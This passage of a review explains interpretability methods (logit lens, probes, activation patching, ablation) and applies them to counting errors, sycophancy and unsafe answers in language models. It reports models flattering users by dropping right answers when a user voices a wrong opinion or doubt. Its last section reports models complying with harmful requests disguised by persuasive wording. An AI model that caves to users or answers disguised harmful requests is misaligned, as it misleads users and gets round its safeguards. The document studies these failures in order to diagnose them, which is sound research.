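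Burns and colleagues, who also used prompts with wrong answers, had found that one model's internal states tracked the truth while its output did not. The logit lens also locates the depth at which the two diverge. The late change may not be a malfunction, since another wrong answer fits the pattern in the prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which the examples add one to every sum. It describes both this task and the wrong-answer prompts as two-step tasks, where the model builds the second step on the result of the first. On that view, the true answer in the middle layers is an intermediate result, which the late layers change to match the pattern in the examples.

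### Counting the letters in a word

Counting is a cleaner test because the prompt gives the model no reason to produce a wrong number. Many people blame counting errors on the tokenizer, since a model that receives "apple" as one token never receives its letters and so seems unable to count the p's. If that were the whole explanation, the failure would be in encoding and no probe should find the right count.

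Datta, Marreddy and colleagues tested this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (April 2026), using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the right answers split evenly between 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to 33% for the base models, the same as guessing, and around 40% for the versions trained to follow instructions. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered "1". The Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers, mostly regardless of the word.

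Probes did far better. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter and tested it on words absent from the training set. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy depended on the position of the state:

| Position of the state | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A single token | letters in that token | above 90% in early layers |
| Last token of the word | letters in the whole word | above 80% |
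| Last token of the prompt | letters in the whole word | below 80% in every layer |

So the tokenizer can't be the full explanation, because the states contain spelling information that the input doesn't show directly. Words with three e's are longer on average than words with one, so length may have helped the probes, but it is unlikely to account for accuracies this high. The tokenizer may still contribute, since the models were less accurate on words split into more tokens, and the table shows that some information is lost on the way to the last position, where the model has to answer.

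To find where the wrong answer took over, Datta and colleagues followed one quantity through the layers with the lens:

gap = probability of the model's answer − probability of the right answer

In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points on average. In the last layer, the attention heads widened it by 9 points and the MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the widening (7.5 points) came from the last MLP. The researchers conclude that the models often compute the right count and that a few late components then suppress it.

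The lens results don't establish much. Datta and colleagues ran this analysis on about 100 prompts per model, all of which the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive at the end. If the early layers give both numbers almost no probability, the gap starts near zero and has to widen somewhere. The only finding is that it widens in the last two layers. This widening doesn't show that the right answer was ever ahead, because the gap also grows when the wrong answer gains and the right one stays the same, as in the example with scores of 4 and 7.

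Comparing these failures with correctly answered prompts would help show whether the count reaches the output scores. Qwen2.5-3B says "1" almost regardless of the word, so its last layers probably push towards "1" even when "1" is right. This would be a constant preference, like the threshold offset that made Qwen3-0.6B answer YES to every logic problem in Villuri and colleagues' study. If the margin between "2" and "1" is still larger for words with two of the letter, subtracting a constant would correct many of the answers. If the margin doesn't depend on the word, the count never reached the output scores, and removing the push towards "1" would only produce different wrong answers. Llama's answers fit a constant preference less well because they vary from word to word without tracking the count.

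### Counting repeated words

The tokenizer is easier to rule out when a model has to count whole words. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Each "apple" is a single common token, so neither spelling nor a glitch token can be the problem. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8. Two larger Qwen models answered 10.

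Venkatesh argues that the failing models represent the right count and that a single late MLP overwrites it. The evidence is that a probe finds the count in every layer after the embedding, the logit lens shows an MLP writing the wrong number at 85% to 93% of the network's depth, and ablating that MLP changes the output. All three pieces of evidence are weaker than they seem, at least for the 1B model.

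The probe predicts a number, so its measure of success is R², the share of the variation in the true count that its predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For Llama-3.2-1B, R² was above 0.99 from layer 1 onwards. But the probe had only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 apples in otherwise identical text, and Venkatesh tested it on each in turn after training on the other twelve. Every extra apple makes the prompt one token longer. If the fixed text takes up 40 tokens, then

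count = length of the prompt − 40

in all 13 prompts. Transformers need position information to process word order, so the last state very likely reflects how long the prompt is. A linear probe can turn that into a perfect count by learning to subtract 40.

The same explanation fits the result Venkatesh presents as critical. In the middle layers, the probe's average error was smaller for repeated words, which the model counts wrongly, than for lists of different words, which it counts correctly (0.09 to 0.25 against 0.29 to 0.52). Venkatesh infers that the model encodes the count more cleanly where it fails. But the repeated-word lists differ only in length, while the lists of different words also differ in content, which adds noise for a probe that measures length.

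If the probe does measure length, the information needed for a right answer is still in the model, which rules out an encoding failure. What remains open is whether the model ever worked out the count, and so whether the failure lies in computation or in readout. A direct test would be to apply the trained probe to a list of nine apples and one banana. A probe that measures length would say 10 and one that measures the count would say 9. Venkatesh gave the models such lists but doesn't report running the probe on them. The behaviour of Qwen2.5-3B, which is right about ten apples, suggests that the two quantities are easy to mix up. With a banana in the middle of the list it still answered 10. (It answered 0 when every word was "banana", so it doesn't just report the length.)

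The lens readings for Llama-3.2-1B don't show the model overwriting a right answer either. When the list had ten apples, the top number going into layer 14 was "12", and the MLP there changed it to "8". The right answer, "10", was among the top five tokens from that layer on but never first. The number going into the layer was also "12" for every other list length Venkatesh tried, from 7 to 15. For a list of twelve apples, the MLP did replace the right number with a wrong one, but "12" was right only by coincidence.

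Llama-3.2-3B is a better case. For lists of 7, 9, 10, 11 and 12 apples, the top numbers going into layer 26 were 6, 8, 10, 10 and 10. These were roughly right, but only the count for 10 apples was exact. The layer's MLP then changed "10" to "14" for the lists of 10, 11 and 12 apples. For the list of 7, it corrected 6 to 7, so the MLP doesn't always make the answer worse.

If an MLP is overwriting a right answer, removing its contribution should bring that answer back. Venkatesh zeroed the output of the suspected MLP in both Llama models. In the 3B model, he also tried replacing the output with its average on lists of different words, which might disturb the network less than zeroing it.

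| Apples in the list | 1B, intact | 1B, MLP zeroed | 3B, MLP zeroed | 3B, MLP averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the 1B model, zeroing the MLP never corrected a wrong answer. It left three wrong answers unchanged, changed two from 8 to 16, and made the model miscount the one list it had counted correctly. The MLP clearly affects the output, but there is no sign that it suppresses a correct answer. Venkatesh acknowledges that the correct answer never emerges and suggests that other components also contribute to the error, but it is at least as likely that this model never computed the count.

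In the 3B model, the averaged version was right for three of the six lists and off by one for the others. The substitute may favour numbers around 10, but the answers rise with the length of the list, so an approximate count seems to reach the output once the MLP's interference is removed. Changing the separator also suggests this. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the apples, the 3B model answered 10, and the same MLP pushed towards the right answer. A readout failure is a reasonable diagnosis here, provided that the model's internal count is taken to be approximate.

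These findings rest on very few observations. Decoding was greedy, so the ten repetitions of each prompt count as one observation. Small changes of wording also mattered. When the 3B model had to "tally" the apples, the lens still showed "8" after layer 26, but the remaining layers changed the answer again and the model answered 10. A number that looks settled 93% of the way through the layers may therefore not be the final answer.

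Llama-3.2-1B counted correctly when the repeated token was "1" or "0", which Venkatesh takes as evidence that a learned association with lists of words causes the error. But "1" and "0" are also the digits in "10", and when "7" was repeated ten times, the model answered 9. Testing more digits and list lengths would show whether the model was counting or repeating digits from the prompt.

### Two numbers and no sum

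The lens can also show that the facts needed for an answer are present but the answer itself is missing. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (July 2026) found this in two much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They asked questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and allowed no written reasoning, so the model had to recall 74 and 6 and add them in one go.

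The prompts had filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. These tokens mean nothing, but each one gives the layers another position at which to compute. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting up to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Because the two recalled numbers and their sum are usually different tokens, a researcher can use the lens to look for each one separately.

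Brauer and colleagues applied the lens to every filler position in the upper half of the network. They subtracted each token's average score over all questions, to remove tokens that always rank high, and added up what was left. These are the results for ten dots, counting only tokens that are numbers:

| | Both recalled numbers in the top two | Sum in the top two | Sum in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
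| DeepSeek V3, right answers | 34.0% | 21.7% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek V3, wrong answers | 55.4% | 2.0% | 15.3% |
| Kimi K2, right answers | 72.4% | 11.2% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K2, wrong answers | 81.8% | 0.7% | 14.0% |

When the models answered wrongly, they had usually recalled both numbers, but the sum was almost never near the top. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the models failed to combine the numbers, which is a computation failure. The recalled numbers are probably easier to find on wrong answers because the sum doesn't push either of them out of the top two places.

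A missing sum would mean little at the position where the model answers, because the lens in the last layers has to show whatever number the model is about to give. The table mostly avoids this problem by covering the filler before that position. The lens can still miss a sum in a form it can't read, and even on right answers the sum reached the top ten only about half the time. A missing sum is therefore weak evidence about any single question, but the difference between right and wrong answers is large and appears in both models. Training a probe to find the sum on wrong answers would be a useful further check.

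There is better evidence that the recalled numbers are where the lens shows them. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that shared one element and differed in the other, and copied stored activations at the filler positions from the first question's run into the second's. With 50 dots, this moved the first question's answer up 70 places in the second run's ranking of next tokens, from 88th to 18th. Copying only the 12 positions where the lens had shown the differing number moved it up 65 places, while copying the other 41 moved it up 12. The positions where the lens showed the number evidently matter to the output. But the model answered both questions in each pair correctly, so the experiment supports the readings of the recalled numbers and doesn't test the missing sum.

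The same method gave a different diagnosis on another task. When DeepSeek V3 was asked for the last letter of the capital of a country or state, the capital's name was among its top two word tokens in 58.3% of right answers and 47.9% of wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 57.5% and 41.6%. Apparently, the model never retrieved the city in some of the wrong answers, and in others it retrieved the city but not the last letter. Strengthening the right answer in the last layers would fix neither kind of error, because the answer isn't there to strengthen. The gains from filler suggest that more room for computation helps modestly.

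Brauer and colleagues also had another language model interpret the top 50 tokens, which raised the share of DeepSeek V3's wrong answers with both numbers recovered from 55.4% to 83.6%. The higher figure is less useful for diagnosis because the list often contains element names, from which the interpreting model can work out the atomic numbers even if DeepSeek V3 hadn't recalled them. In a test on right answers, the interpreting model still named both numbers 39.2% of the time after the researchers had replaced them with random ones.

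### What the lens can't show

The logit lens reads only content that is already in the form of output tokens. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) identifies its main limitation as the assumption that intermediate states use the same directions as the vocabulary. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) adds that the lens can reveal only concepts that fit in a single token. The Qwen2.5 tokenizer splits "10" into "1" and "0", so in the counting study Venkatesh couldn't follow the right answer through those models' layers. Judgements such as "this request is harmful" or "the user is probably a child" may have no token of their own. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information that later layers rely on may never appear as a top token.

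*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives an idea of how much the lens can miss. For simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or its past tense, Nadaf averaged the model's states on prompts with solved examples and subtracted the average on prompts without them. Adding the difference to the model's states on new prompts without examples often made the model do the task. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, this steering worked even though the lens, applied to the unsteered model, found the right answer in no more than a tenth of cases at any layer. Nadaf had expected steering to fail in such combinations. The reverse, where the lens found the answer but steering failed, happened in only three.

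A simplified tuned lens closed only one of 14 such gaps, so misaligned directions don't seem to be the main reason. A small nonlinear probe found the answer in five of the ten combinations. In the five where it failed, the model may not have computed the answer until it was steered, so there would have been nothing for the lens to find. The scoring probably also exaggerates the gap, because for most tasks steering counted as successful if the right word appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the lens had to identify it as the next token.

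The same limitation applies to the depth at which a wrong answer appears. In Llama-3.2-1B, the lens showed no numbers until layer 13 of 16, and the wrong "8" appeared at layer 14. The model may have reached 8 at that layer, or much earlier in a form that wasn't yet a number token. Right answers appear just as late. In Qwen2.5-7B, which counts the apples correctly, the first number appeared at 87.5% of the depth, the same depth at which "8" took over in Llama-3.2-1B. Venkatesh's tests on the 3B model point to an earlier cause. For two wordings of the question, the lens showed "10" going into layer 26, but the MLP there changed it to "14" for only one of them. Something in the state that the lens didn't show must have caused the difference, and Venkatesh places the trigger somewhere before that layer.

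## Interventions: which components cause the error

The lens shows where a wrong answer becomes readable, but the cause may lie in an earlier state that the lens can't read. To find the cause, researchers change one part of the processing while the model runs and check whether the answer changes. They either copy in a state from another run (activation patching) or remove what a component contributes (ablation).

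### Patching and ablation, step by step

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains patching with an example about landmarks. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the output of one component, such as an attention head. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's output with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

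Most patches move the answer only part of the way, so researchers usually measure the effect on the scores. Suppose a model answers a chemistry question correctly with D, but switches to B when the user says "I believe the answer is (B)". Let Δ be the logit of D minus the logit of B. The normalised logit difference is

(Δ patched − Δ target) ÷ (Δ plain − Δ target)

The plain run is the one without the opinion, and the target run is the one the researcher patches into. With some invented logits:

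| Run | Logit of D | Logit of B | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Target, unpatched | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| Target, patched | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The result is (1 + 3) ÷ (5 + 3) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the plain run's preference. The model returns to D once Δ rises above 0, which here corresponds to a value of 3/8, so a patch can correct the answer without fully undoing the opinion's effect.

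Ablation replaces a component's output and doesn't require a matched pair of prompts. The simplest kind sets the output to zero. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation substitutes its output on some other prompt.

### Sycophancy as a late override

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. It suits these methods well because the same model often answers correctly when nobody states an opinion, which rules out missing knowledge as the cause of the error.

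In *When Truth Is Overridden* (August 2025), Wang, Li and colleagues gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a user's opinion that was always wrong. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed little preference for any answer in the early layers, and the user's answer became dominant around layer 19. They then patched layer 32, where the lens's predictions with and without the opinion differed most. Copying that layer's state from a run without the opinion into a run with it cut Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse copy raised agreement to 47% in runs without the opinion. They conclude that the opinion overrides learned knowledge in the deeper layers.

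The patching result doesn't support that conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. If "layer 32" means the output of the last one, only the scoring step comes after it, so replacing the state there replaces the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that patching the whole final state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. The patch would therefore have worked equally well wherever in the network the opinion caused the error.

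The lens readings don't have this problem, but they fit the word "override" only loosely. Wang and colleagues found that when the user stated an opinion, Llama did not strongly prefer the right answer at any layer, so the late layers had no visible right answer to override.

### The opinion arrives before the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) patched at every layer instead of only at the end. They took questions from science, medicine and engineering and kept those that a model answered correctly alone but wrongly when the user backed a particular wrong option. At least one wrong opinion made Llama-3.1-8B answer wrongly on 32.8% of the questions it had reliably answered correctly. Every prompt ended with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token had to be a letter.

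The lens again showed nothing until late. At layer 16 of the plain run, the right answer's share of the probability among the four letters was still 0.23, slightly below chance. From layer 17 it rose sharply, as did the user's answer in the opinion run. But when Chen and colleagues patched the last token's state from the plain run into the opinion run, the normalised logit difference began to rise around layer 12. By then, something at the last position was already pushing the model towards the user's answer, in a form that the lens couldn't read. (Patches at much earlier layers do nothing, presumably because the opinion hasn't reached the last position yet and later layers can still fetch it from the prompt.)

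This result alone could mislead because the two runs end in different letters. Patching any component that helps choose a letter would show an effect, even if that component has nothing to do with opinions. Chen and colleagues therefore built a control prompt with no opinion, in which the right option and one wrong option swap letters while their texts stay in place. If the right letter changes from D to B, for example, the model correctly answers B. Patching the plain run into this label-swapped run had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. The model therefore retrieves its answer from layer 17 onwards, and the effect that begins around layer 12 comes from the opinion.

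Chen and colleagues then patched one attention head at a time. From layer 17 on, largely the same heads mattered in the opinion run and the label-swapped run (a correlation of 0.85). They call these answer-retrieval heads. Among earlier heads the correlation was only 0.26, and a few had a clear effect only when the user had stated an opinion. Probes on the output of these opinion heads detected the user's answer but largely failed to detect the right one. Probes on the answer-retrieval heads detected the right answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run.

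This evidence suggests that the late heads work as usual but retrieve the wrong item. The opinion heads seem to carry a reference, something like "the option the user named", that later heads look up in the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that copying an opinion head's output into an unrelated trivia question raised the score of the original question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as copying an answer-retrieval head's output did. That makes sense if the new prompt contains nothing that matches the reference.

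Sycophancy of this kind looks like a computation failure. The model represents the question, the options and the opinion, but the opinion misdirects the step that retrieves the answer. In a readout failure, the model would compute the right answer and then lose it. The model may still represent the right answer somewhere in the opinion run, since the probes covered only selected heads, but these experiments don't show the late layers discarding it.

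### What happens without the opinion heads

If the opinion heads cause the error, disabling them should reduce agreement without damaging the model's knowledge. Chen and colleagues tested this by patching the strongest heads together and by ablating heads singly:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer retrieval begins after layer | 16 | 17 | 27 |
| Agreement after patching the top heads | 13.5% (4 heads) | 18.6% (10 heads) | 23.0% (10 heads) |
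| Largest gain in accuracy with an opinion, one head ablated | 44 points | 16.0 points | 17.8 points |
| Largest loss of accuracy without an opinion, one head ablated | 6 points | 4.9 points | 5.3 points |

Agreement starts at 100% because the test includes only questions on which the opinion swayed the model. Ablation can therefore only lower it, and removing any set of heads would probably change some nearly tied answers. Ablating random early heads would show how many. But accuracy without an opinion also starts at 100%, and it fell much less, so general damage is unlikely to explain the result.

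Patching and ablation test slightly different things here. The plain and opinion runs differ only in the opinion, so patching a head replaces only the part of its output that depends on the opinion. Ablation zeroes the head, which also removes anything else it does. A head with a strong patching effect may therefore be a poor one to ablate, and Chen and colleagues ranked the heads for cumulative ablation by their individual ablation results rather than their patching effects.

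Eight of Llama's top ten heads reappeared in each of three variations: trivia questions without lettered options, a correction in the second turn of a conversation, and an opinion that described the answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. The heads therefore can't just be copying a letter or a word.

Chen and colleagues also compared Llama with its base version, using a simpler prompt. The ten strongest answer-retrieval heads had almost the same average effect in both (0.117 in the base model and 0.118 after instruction training), but the average effect of the ten strongest early heads rose from 0.051 to 0.116. Instruction training apparently strengthened a signal that was already in the base model, rather than creating this form of sycophancy.

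Chen and colleagues' results suggest weakening the opinion signal before retrieval starts and leaving the late heads alone, though the best place to make a lasting change is a separate question. Protecting a right answer near the output is the obvious remedy if late layers override it.

### "Are you sure?" and longer reasoning

A user can also express doubt without proposing an answer. When the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Llama abandoned the right answer on 38.6% of the questions it could answer. The early heads involved were mostly different from those involved when the user stated an opinion. Head effects in the two cases correlated at only 0.27, and four of the top ten heads were the same.

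Some of the new heads had slightly reduced the model's agreement when the user named an answer. Probes on several of them detected the right answer after the user's challenge, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. The probe result alone is weak evidence, because the model has just given the right answer and any head that attends to the conversation could carry it. But restoring the heads' earlier output also moved the model back towards that answer, so suppression is a reasonable interpretation. Repairing the opinion heads would probably leave much of this behaviour unchanged. The finding is based on Llama and Mistral, because Gemma changed its answer in response to plain doubt too rarely for the analysis.

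All these models had to answer immediately, but a model that reasons in writing first can change its decision along the way. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, used a tuned lens at ten points in the reasoning of three models and found that the preference for the user's answer shifted as the text progressed. In Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning reduced the rate at which a user's suggestion replaced a right answer from 50.5% to 25.1%. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 8.1% to 17.2%, so reasoning doesn't reliably reduce the error.

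Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, intervened on the written reasoning. For each sentence, he compared 20 continuations from the text just before it with continuations from the text that included it. He called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share of right answers by at least 50 percentage points. In a reasoning model based on Llama, 87% of the sycophantic responses contained such a sentence, most often 5% to 15% of the way through. Only 13% of the correct responses had a sentence that raised the share of right answers by at least that much.

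Duszenko takes this difference to mean that correct reasoning is spread over many steps. A ceiling effect may explain part of the difference, since a model that already answers correctly most of the time cannot gain 50 points. The sycophantic anchors are still useful for diagnosis. In these models, the place to intervene may be a sentence the model has just written, which a study of only the prompt's last token would miss.

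### Layers that change most and layers that do the damage

The layer where internal states differ most between a successful run and a failed one may not be the layer that causes the failure. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, using maths problems containing typos, scanning errors and similar noise. For each layer, they measured how far the noise moved the average internal state, and how many wrong answers became right when they patched in the clean state.

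The two measures peaked at different layers. In Llama-3-8B, the difference between clean and noisy states grew with depth, but patching worked best at layer 1 and stayed above its baseline only through layer 8. The measures were negatively correlated across layers (−0.72 to −0.88) in Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5, the two models on which patching was reliable enough for the main comparison. The late layers changed most because they received an earlier error and amplified it. The layers at which a small trained correction helped most followed a third pattern.

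(Early patches worked here but not in the sycophancy study, presumably because they replaced the damaged text's own states. Chen and colleagues changed only the last position, which the opinion had yet to reach.)

The negative correlation is less precise than it sounds. An early error has many layers in which to grow, and an early patch has many layers in which to help, so one measure would tend to rise with depth and the other to fall even if they had no deeper connection. Neighbouring layers are also so similar that Labiosa and colleagues estimate the effective number of independent observations at only three to five. The result for Phi-3.5 is hard to reconcile with their own description of that model, which says both measures are high in the early layers. Still, the Llama-3-8B result is enough to show that a large change in a layer doesn't mean the layer caused the failure.

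### When other components react

Ablation can also miss a component that matters. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed an important attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its support for the answer. Late MLPs that normally suppressed the leading answer also suppressed it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

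The *direct effect* of a layer is what its own output adds to the logit, and its *total effect* is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers respond. If a layer adds 2 directly and later layers compensate for 70% of that, ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6. It would look less important than a layer that adds 1 and for which later layers don't compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation for single attention heads in several models, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

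A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is harmless, and labels based on ablation can be unreliable for the same reason. In their study of reworded maths problems, Han and colleagues call a model's failures "distributed" if single-layer patching repairs fewer than 10% of them and ablating attention helps more often than ablating MLPs, and "entangled" if ablating MLPs helps more often. Compensation could easily change which ablation helps more often, and therefore which label the failures get.

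Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, reply that nothing is being repaired. On their account, some units oppose the main signal all the time, in proportion to its strength. When a researcher removes the signal, the opposition goes with it, which looks like a rescue. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models, where one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They set those neurons to different levels and measured how much other units supported the right verdict:

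support = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons carry no information about the verdict, and −1 when they carry the opposite of the truth. A unit with own = 1 and γ = −2 gives −1, +1 and +3 at those three levels. It follows the same rule throughout, though its response can look like a backup switching on. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights of this kind. The measured responses were close to straight lines, whereas a backup that switched on only after damage would have produced a jump.

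The same analysis shows that setting a neuron to zero isn't neutral. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false counterpart. The uninformative value is 4, halfway between them. Zero is well below 3, so zeroing the neuron on the true statement reverses the signal and makes it four times as large (λ = −4), rather than removing it. On the false statement, zeroing strengthens the signal.

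The evidence for counterweights comes mainly from one task measured at a single token, so it doesn't rule out backups elsewhere. Whether the network contains counterweights or backups, compensation is a smaller problem for the opinion heads, because it tends to hide effects and theirs were large. Zeroing the heads might still have exaggerated their effects, but patching in the values they take when no opinion is given also reduced agreement.

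### Patches that create an effect

An attention head can do several jobs, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction within its output, or within some other state. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

patched state = B + (A · v − B · v) v

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along a direction in a model's internal state can change the output even when that direction plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Suppose the state is (2, 0) in run A and (−2, 0) in run B, and later layers read only the second number. Replacing B's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with A's turns B's state into (0, 2). The later layers now read 2 instead of 0, so the output changes. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses the diagonal to represent the concept that separates A from B.

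A real case comes from a task where a model has to work out which of two named people receives something. A trained search found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, though that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. The method can also succeed. It found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses it.

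Tanyel and Ayvaz report that other researchers dispute that the first direction worked through a dormant pathway, and they offer an explanation that doesn't require one. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole state has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2. A search for large effects will tend to select parts whose effects exceed that of the whole. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, a direction trained to have a large effect moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

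A simple safeguard is therefore to patch the whole state at the same place and compare the effects. In the two-number example, copying all of A into B doesn't change the output, which exposes the illusion. Chen and colleagues copied each head's whole output and trained nothing, so their results avoid this particular illusion.

### More than one explanation can fit

Even perfect interventions may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Several parts of it reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their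 own. Two algorithms also scored perfectly on the intervention tests, each at several places in the network.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. The pragmatic one is that an explanation needn't be unique, because it only has to predict the model's behaviour or let people control it. Another is to demand stricter criteria, and a third is to require that an explanation pass several different kinds of test.

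The pragmatic answer is mostly good enough for repairing a failure, as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions for the prompts that matter, though they may not. On the multiple-choice questions alone, the opinion heads could have been copying a letter. The trivia questions, which have no letters, ruled that out, but the heads could still have been copying the words of the answer. Only prompts in which the user described an answer without using any of its words ruled out that explanation. XOR has just four possible inputs, so there are no new ones on which to test rival explanations. A language model can be given any number of new prompts for which the rivals might make different predictions, but it also has far more components from which to build rivals.

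## Unsafe answers: was the harm missed or not acted on?

Researchers have combined probes, steering and ablation to study why models answer harmful requests. They look for separate internal signals for harm and refusal to tell whether a model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway.

### Computing a harmfulness direction

The usual method starts with a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. The researcher runs the model on all of them, records the state at one layer and one token position, and averages each set. If μ_H is the harmful average and μ_N the harmless one, the harmfulness direction is

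v = (μ_H − μ_N) ÷ ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. A new prompt with state h has the harmfulness score h · v. Suppose states had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (0, −3) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 2.6 and the harmless one −2.4. A new prompt with the state (2, 1) scores 2.0, which is close to the harmful average, so it looks harmful.

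This method has no weights to fit, so it is less likely than a trained probe to pick up quirks of individual prompts. But it picks up every average difference between the two sets, including differences in topic or style. The names are also confusing, because many papers subtract the same two averages and call the result a *refusal* direction. Often the directions differ only in the token position where researchers record the states.

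### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's internal states at two positions: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the short template that chat software adds after the request. They used harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the request, the states for the answered harmful requests were close to those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model answered.

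So the states seem to reflect harm at the first position and the model's coming decision at the second. The result at the second position is unsurprising, since the model produces the first token of its reply from there. The result at the first position is more informative, because it shows that the states can reflect harm even when the model goes on to answer.

In Llama 2, the directions from the two positions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. Adding either direction makes the model refuse a harmless request, so refusals can't show whether the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed the request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed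 the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction didn't change it.

The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, because a direction that only promoted refusals would be unlikely to produce "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is weaker. Adding that direction changed the correct "Certainly" to "No" when the request was about making a bomb. If the direction promotes "No" regardless of the question, the test can't show whether it also changes the model's judgement. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online post about the paper objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting words of refusal.

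A classifier built on the harm signal caught 75% of the harmful requests that had got past Qwen2's refusals through persuasive wording, so in most of these cases the model represented the harm but didn't act on it. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, caught only 17.8% of the same requests.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the separation between the harm and refusal directions depends on depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and most different in the late layers. At the end of the prompt, one way of disguising a harmful request lowered only the refusal signal, another lowered only the harm signal, and a third lowered both. The model answered requests disguised in the second way despite a high refusal signal, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which that signal decides the outcome.

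For the first two kinds of disguise, the harm signal was strong while the model was writing its reply. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model can detect harm in its own text after missing it in the request. This is plausible because an openly harmful reply is easier to detect than a disguised request. But they took each reading at the token where the signal peaked for that kind of request, which makes a strong signal more likely.

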